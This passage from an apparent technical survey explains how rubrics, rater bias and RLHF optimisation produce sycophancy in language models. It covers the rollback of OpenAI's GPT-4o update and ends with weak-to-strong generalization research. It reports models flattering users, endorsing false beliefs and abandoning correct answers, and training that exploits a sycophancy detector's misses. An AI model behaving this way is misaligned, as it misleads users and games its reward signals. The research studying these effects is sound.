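An AI judge often works from a rubric, a written list of what to reward. A flaw in the rubric, like a flaw in annotators' guidelines, can affect every label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics that reward desirable qualities can also reward sycophancy by accident.

The researchers began with 3,602 values derived from a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI, and looked for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Of the 50 strongest candidates, 86% led the judge to favour excessive emotional validation and 52% to favour matching the user's opinion. The researchers chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded it. The one for social harmony rewarded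 responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote several responses, the judge scored them, and training made the responses with above-average scores more likely:

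adjustment for a response = (its score − the group's average score) / the spread of scores in the group

Dividing by the spread can give even a small preference for agreement a large effect when the responses are otherwise equally good.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested the models on about 3,300 messages designed to invite sycophancy. Models trained to favour the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained to favour the opposites. This difference of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

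A judge with a neutral rubric produced a sycophancy rate of 37.89%, so the chosen values added about two points to an already high rate, and their opposites removed about one. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can contain this error, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A developer can find and correct the faulty sentence in a rubric more easily than a human rater's habits.

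Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without any new labels. They gave 14 already trained models a short description of the user directly before the user's message. When the description fitted the message's supposed writer, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 6.97. A description of someone else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. But they are evidence that a model can become more sycophantic when it has information about the user, even with no change to its training labels.

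### Raters under the same strain

Working conditions could also bias preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may start to reward different responses, for example ones that offer strong emotional reassurance early on. Preference datasets combine labels from raters in different states. If r(A, s) is the score that a rater in state s would give response A, then

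probability that raters prefer A = the average over all states s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

If stress pushes judgments mostly the same way, a reward model learns the shift as though it were part of what people want.

Suppose that when two responses are equally good, rested raters pick the warmer one half the time and strained raters pick it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the warmer response wins 56% of comparisons. That matches the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. Two strained raters would also agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for two rested raters. Keeping only the labels on which raters agreed would therefore make the bias worse.

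These numbers are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but report no measurements. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who review harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare ordinary responses. Some workers may do both if companies move them between tasks.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose first checking whether the responses of publicly available models show the expected pattern of reassurance. That pattern could have other causes, including the cheerful example answers that Yang and colleagues found. Existing preference datasets often record when a rater chose, but seldom how long the rater had been working or what they had seen beforehand. A more direct test would have the same people repeat the same comparisons, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and record their working conditions each time.

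## From biased comparisons to sycophantic models

In two of the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, excluding ties. A model trained on such choices may agree with mistaken users far more often than that, or less often than it did before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out which happens, first for the step from raters' choices to a reward model and then for the step from the reward model to the assistant.

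### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Developers usually fit a reward model by assuming that every response has a score, and that only the difference between two scores affects how often raters prefer one response to the other. In the most common version, the *Bradley-Terry model*,

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ again turns a number into a probability. Turned around, the formula gives the score difference that a preference implies, which is ln(P/(1 − P)). If 60% of raters prefer A, its score must be ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. If 90% do, it must be 2.20 higher.

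Now take a message in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. The bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues is

B = the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs

with each reply weighted by how often the model writes it before preference training. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly and there are enough comparisons, ln(P/(1 − P)) equals the difference between the two scores in every pair. Averaging gives

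B = average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies

So if B is positive, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and if B is negative, it scores correction higher.

B depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer a reply. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average, the opposite of what the win rate alone would suggest.

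Real raters may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that even then, a positive B produces a gap in scores in favour of agreement if B is large compared with the reward model's errors in predicting raters' choices. Otherwise the gap can be negative. In one of their examples, with four responses, B is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

They also suggest why B might be positive. A rater who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing reply is the correct one, and this should happen most often when the same person writes the message and judges the replies. They haven't tested this conjecture. It fits the results from Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own messages and showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, but that dataset differs from the others in many ways.

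### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the ideal solution,

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

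Suppose there are only two possible replies, and 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees. That reply's reward is then 0.41 higher, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 when β is 5.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% |

With weak optimisation, an undecided model learns to agree as often as raters prefer it to. It agrees 88% of the time under strong optimisation, though 40% of the raters wanted a correction. As β grows further, the model behaves more like a classifier trained on ample data, which always gives the most common label. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before optimisation changes much less.

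With more than two replies, Shapira and colleagues' general result is

change in the chance of agreeing = covariance of agreement with e^(β × reward) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. Optimisation therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-reward replies of the starting model. In the two-reply example with β = 1, a model that is equally likely to give either reply has a covariance of 0.125 and a Z of 1.25. The probability of agreeing therefore rises by 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

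Weak optimisation favours whichever group of replies has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the few replies with the highest rewards, which can favour the other group. Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while 19 in 20 corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining one is so good that its reward is 5. Agreeing replies have the higher average, so a model that starts at 50% agreement rises to about 52% under weak optimisation (β = 0.1). Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it agrees only about 25% of the time, because training shifts it towards the excellent corrections. If a few flattering replies were unusually persuasive and earned the highest rewards, strong optimisation would increase agreement instead.

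Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method, called *best-of-N*, except that only the ranking of the rewards matters. In the two-reply example, the method selects an agreeing reply whenever the sample contains one. With four samples from a model that is equally likely to agree or disagree, that happens 94% of the time, and the figure would be the same even if only 51% of raters had preferred agreement.

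### What real reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user either offered a guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive replies received a higher average reward than the replies meant to be accurate. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

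Correction had the higher average on most prompts, but the gap may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user could have made replies more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asks for the model's favourite colour, involves no false belief. The researchers also did not ask raters to judge these replies, so the measurement doesn't test whether B predicts the gap.

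They then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model that had not been told to agree with or correct the user. As N increased, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on prompts where it favoured correction. Some match was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the replies, but the result shows that the gap carries over to another model's ordinary replies. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

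Sharma and colleagues had found a similar mixture in the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In their test of common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time. When they used this preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, the chosen replies deferred less to the user's beliefs about factual answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated more of these mistakes about poems and increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked.

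### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = ln(m₁/m₀)/β, or zero if that is negative

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the two-reply example, λ is 0.41 at any strength of optimisation, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves an undecided model at 50%.

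The model trained with this penalty stays closer to the ordinary result of RLHF than any other model that agrees no more than the starting model does, so it should keep most of what it learned from the reward model about other qualities. It also keeps any agreement the starting model already had before preference training. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so developers would use a single average value. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

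The penalty requires a detector that can tell whether a reply agrees with the user, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief or the reply endorses it indirectly. Someone also has to know whether the belief is false, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. This requires accurate labels for these messages, but the penalty was needed because the raters' labels for them were unreliable.

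Training can also exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses the one agreeing reply in ten that opens with a polite reservation before endorsing the belief. These replies make up 5% of an undecided model's output before training. With β = 5 and a penalty of 0.41, their share grows to 29%, and total agreement rises to 62%, whereas it would stay at 50% if the detector missed nothing. The penalty still helps, since agreement would reach 88% without it, but the detector introduces a systematic error of its own.

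### Models from different developers

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%, the largest drop, while GPT-4 was affected least. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another early study, in which simply asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

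Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 later models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by sending each the same 3,298 messages. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

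Other comparisons from 2026 also found large differences. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested assistants from several model families on multiple-choice questions that hinted at a wrong answer. The assistants switched from the correct answer to the hinted one in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of hint. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured how much the user's wording influenced six models' verdicts on personal conflicts. When the user stated a view plainly and with moderate confidence, Llama, Mistral and Gemma scored between 0.42 and 0.68, and three Claude models scored about 0.2. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tended to stay neutral on debatable questions of philosophy and ethics, whereas older models had tended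 to agree with the user.

The tests measure different things, so their rates are not comparable. But on identical messages, models' rates ranged from below 1% to almost half, which shows that training on human judgments does not inevitably produce sycophancy. Comparing models can therefore sometimes expose this error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and was withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

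OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including to the use of memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

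Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

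The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of label it had just added to the reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will do well in the test by flattering them. A classifier has the same advantage when its test labels come from the same source as its training labels.

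On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which a reward that favours agreement makes a model more sycophantic. But it is limited evidence of cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things changed at once, and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal.

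### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues concluded that most sycophancy predates preference training. They based this on tests of three models, using the versions that the developers had published after each stage of training. The base versions had been trained only to predict text, and not yet on example answers or comparisons. Each figure in the table is the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

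| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
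| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on how often models protected the user's self-image. The largest late increase came after preference training, when reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

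These results don't rule out an earlier influence from raters. Other models wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. A bias in their raters' choices could have reached the new models through those answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they measure two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. One test added a claim to the question, such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the claim reduced the model's preference for its own answer over B, because a confident model may keep its answer even when the claim strongly influences it. The base models already responded to such claims, and a professor's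 claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendants, and the direction of the descendants' response matched the base model's in 196 of 200 cases.

In the other test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This tendency was already present after fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3 and strengthened it in OLMo 2. So learning from text seems to explain much of the deference to a claim in the question. Giving in to an objection comes mainly from later training, though not necessarily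 from preference labels.

Base models are hard to test fairly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reported that four of five base models switched to a hinted answer only 0.2% to 4% as often as their trained versions. Gupta and colleagues offer a likely explanation for such results, which is that most base models rarely answer correctly when a question is formatted as a chat, so they have few correct answers to switch from. When they presented the questions as plain text, base models followed hints often, and in four of six models later training reduced this tendency.

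Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Learning to act as an assistant was apparently enough to carry over a habit the model already had in plain text, even though no label rewarded agreement. In the final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, hints came to influence the model's answers more in 12 of 13 tests, and again no rater chose between replies.

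### Reversing the labels

The most direct test of whether labels cause sycophancy is to change only the labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. OLMo 3's developers had used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. For about half of the comparisons, they had treated the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the reply from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone judging the replies.

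Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The larger Qwen model did this 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo 3's rate was 12% before DPO and 32% afterwards. When they trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts, replies and starting model, so the labels must have caused the difference.

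Yet checking the labels one at a time would have revealed almost nothing to correct. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons included a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect on the trained model's sycophancy. The model seems to have picked it up from many small differences between the two Qwen models' replies. In 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The labels may be right individually, since the large model's replies probably were better, but as a set they are systematically biased.

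Yang and colleagues found that preference training made the same OLMo 3 model give in to objections only 3.3 percentage points more often, compared with 20 points in this study. Their test used stronger objections, some with reasons or cited sources. The model also already gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase. For Tülu 3, whose developers had GPT-4-style judges choose between replies from many models, both groups found a slight decrease. The effect of preference training therefore depends on where the comparisons come from and how the model is tested.

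### User profiles and system prompts

Information about the user may also cause inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the rate of such agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a description of the user came directly before the message, but by 2.4 points when a long technical conversation separated the two. Earlier conversation with personal content raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points without a description, even when that conversation came from a different user.

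The extra text in these experiments could be activating a habit the models learned from their training labels, although the labels themselves didn't change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only released models. Running their test on an open model before and after preference training would show whether that stage makes it more sensitive to information about the user. Personalisation can't fully explain the sycophancy, because some models agreed inappropriately with almost half of the messages when given no information about the user. OpenAI wrote of the GPT-4o update that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

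System prompts are easier to rule out as a necessary cause. Yao and colleagues used none, and the released models still gave in to objections. But system prompts can strengthen or weaken the behaviour considerably. Late that Sunday, OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its update by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, while users kept talking to the same trained model until the rollback reached them. For products such as ChatGPT, where outsiders can't see the instructions or the training data, a sudden change in sycophancy is therefore poor evidence about the labels.

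## Strong students trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 learned a bad habit from two other models' replies, although hardly any single label was wrong. But a student can also end up more accurate than the model that labelled its data, which Burns and colleagues called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They had both a clean label and the supervisor's label for every example, so they could count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student copied.

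### How much students improve on their supervisors

The experiments compare three accuracies: the supervisor's, the student's, and that of the same student model trained on clean labels instead. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (clean-label model − supervisor)

A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would have with clean labels.

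In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues used the old image model AlexNet as the supervisor. They trained two students on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs. Both students were simple classifiers built on versions of DINO, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
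| Same model trained on clean labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The stronger DINO model reached higher accuracy as a student but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap (PGR), because that gap was larger. A lower PGR therefore doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

The main experiments used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The models answered yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, chose the first move in chess puzzles, and predicted which responses raters had preferred in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

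| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Raters' preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gain was smallest on predicting raters' preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants. The "clean" labels for that task were the raters' choices, so even a student with a PGR of 100% would have learned any bias those raters had toward long or flattering answers.

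Training the student beforehand on the text of the responses, without indicating which ones raters preferred, raised the PGR for predicting raters' preferences by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Using a chain of models, each of which labelled data for the next larger one, helped on chess but not on predicting raters' preferences.

### Signs of copying

Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it only on those 70%. If a student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three tasks and for students of every size.

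When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. Each example was new to the student, so it can't have been memorising labels and must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when the student's accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on raters' preferences and 15 points on language questions.

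A developer without clean labels can't tell when the student matches them best. On language questions, stopping training when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping when it best matched the clean labels. With unlimited data, a student that only fitted its labels would copy the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

### Equal error rates, different errors

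The most direct evidence on systematic errors comes from three experiments in which Burns and colleagues changed the kind of mistake in the labels. The simplest experiment used the features that a medium-sized language model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisors were simple classifiers that could use only some of these features. The students could use more, so every student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 clean labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions.

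The students improved little on these supervisors and copied many of their mistakes. The researchers then flipped enough clean labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on those labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The students were about as accurate as that supervisor was without the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

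The next experiment used ordinary fine-tuning and six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. The researchers made each of the other five by flipping the clean labels of a different group of questions: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those that a strong model trained on clean labels was least sure about, and those it got right most confidently.

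The PGR varied widely between the six sets. Students trained on a weak model's labels often improved for a while before they began to copy its mistakes. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students began copying the errors much sooner. With randomly flipped labels, they often kept improving throughout training. Question length is an easy feature to learn, and a large model quickly learned the error that went with it.

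In the last experiment, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict as an opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect", and asked what the student thought. A student could match every label by repeating the opinion. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students had the same knowledge as before, but training no longer favoured using it. The set-up is also likely to produce sycophancy, because it rewards agreeing with whatever view the prompt contains.

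This is an extreme case, since real supervisors don't write their answers into the question. But a model that can predict its supervisor's answer from the question is in much the same position.

### Rewarding the student for its own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student tries to match. Their *confidence loss* replaces each of the supervisor's labels with a mixture:

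target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight α rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learns the task from the labels. The full value is 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student classifies it as correct. The target is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training makes the student more confident in its own classification even though the supervisor's label favours "incorrect".

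With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mostly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, a student's answers matched the clean labels better than they matched the labels it had trained on.

The method performed slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and it had little effect when supervisor and student were of similar strength. It also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be yes. The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes.

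The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student predicts by the time α is high. If the student has already learned the supervisor's mistake, its answer in the example is "no" and the target drops to 0.05, which is further from the truth than the supervisor's 0.2. Errors that students learn early should therefore be the hardest for this method to remove. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although the loss helped on several tasks.

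### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai give an exact formula for a simplified case, in which the student learns to predict numbers from a fixed set of features and has ample data. The supervisor's error has a part that the student's features can express, e_in, and a part that they can't, e_out. The two parts are uncorrelated, so

supervisor's squared error = e_in² + e_out²

student's squared error = A + e_in²

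where the squares are averages over all inputs and A is the error the student would have even with clean labels. The student inherits e_in in full and none of e_out. It beats its supervisor when e_out² is larger than A.

Suppose a teacher marks handwritten essays, and a model learns to predict the marks from typed copies. The teacher is too generous to long essays and to neat handwriting. The typed copies preserve length but not handwriting, and we assume handwriting is unrelated to anything in the text. The copies also leave out the diagrams, which deserve marks, so the model would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels.

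| | Mostly swayed by handwriting | Mostly swayed by length |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error from handwriting | 4 | 1 |
| Teacher's error from length | 1 | 4 |
| Teacher's total error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The numbers come from Li and Cai, but the essays are invented. One of two equally accurate teachers produces a student better than itself, and the other produces a student worse than itself. In a simulated group of supervisors whose errors had this kind of structure, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore not get the best student.

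Taken literally, the formula implies that a student able to express everything its supervisor can will filter out none of the supervisor's errors, which is what happened with the science questions. But real students learn from limited data, and the errors they copy depend on which features they learn in the time available. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed this for linear models trained step by step in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. Such a student learns the prominent features in its data and barely learns the faint ones, so it copies the supervisor's errors along the prominent features and reduces the rest.

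A student's accuracy can rise and then fall during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that, for small image networks, a student with plenty of data corrects its supervisor's labels early in training. It also reports the observation that too much further training can undo the improvement.

Students correct some of their supervisor's random errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor and a student that both use regularisation, a penalty on complicated rules. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, it fitted noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty could smooth out the resulting errors. If the supervisor's penalty was already optimal or larger, the student never did better than the supervisor. In a separate analysis, they showed that a student could learn the easy,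 task-specific part of a problem from its supervisor and keep its own knowledge of a harder part that the supervisor had missed.

Results for other linear models are more encouraging. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can improve on its supervisor whether bias or variance dominates the error. In some cases, the student's error fell at the best possible rate as data increased, even though more data did not reduce the supervisor's error. However, the bias in this model comes from how the supervisor fits its data, not from consistently mislabelling one type of input.

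A common way to express the gain is through the *misfit*, which measures how far the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form, which goes back to work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

When ε is small, all of the student's disagreement with its labels is improvement. A student that matches its labels closely can't have gained much, which is one reason supervisors that resemble their students tend to be less useful. But a student can also disagree because it is wrong, in which case ε is large. Measuring ε requires clean labels.

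### How many clean labels it takes

Li and Cai calculated how many clean labels a developer needs to decide whether a student would do better than its supervisor. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so a difference half as large requires four times as many labels. In simulations with two unrelated comparisons, 175 clean labels were enough to get both right nine times in ten. With 256 unrelated comparisons, 749 were needed. When all the comparisons were effectively the same, 100 to 110 labels were enough, however many comparisons there were.

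The other decision is how much weight to give each of several supervisors. If the developer estimates the weights from n clean labels,

expected extra error ≤ v² × d / n

Here v² is an upper limit on how far the clean labels typically lie from a reference prediction, and d is the number of open questions about the supervisors, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 clean labels, the extra error is at most 0.01, whatever the student's size.

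These are small numbers, but they come from linear models and synthetic data. They also depend on the clean labels covering the inputs that the supervisors get wrong. If a type of input makes up one example in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. Li and Cai point out that more unlabelled data can't make up for this.

Clean labels can also bring out knowledge that a student has but doesn't use. Burns and colleagues used clean labels to train simple classifiers on the internal features of their language models, and the classifiers reached an average accuracy of 72%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on a weak supervisor's labels, the classifiers reached 78%, not far below the 82% from fine-tuning the models on clean labels alone. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's features, even though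 the student's own answers still contained many of the supervisor's mistakes.

### When the error depends on the background

Most pictures of cows show pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a weak model may partly judge the animal by the background. Researchers call the link between animal and background a *spurious correlation*, because the background usually goes with the answer but doesn't determine it. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when such a model labels data for a stronger one.

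In their theory, a share η₁ of the supervisor's training examples are unusual, such as cows in the desert, and so are a share η₂ of the examples it labels for the student. The test set is half typical and half unusual. If the student represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the supervisor and has plenty of labels, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: 1 + b + (½ − η₁)² × m

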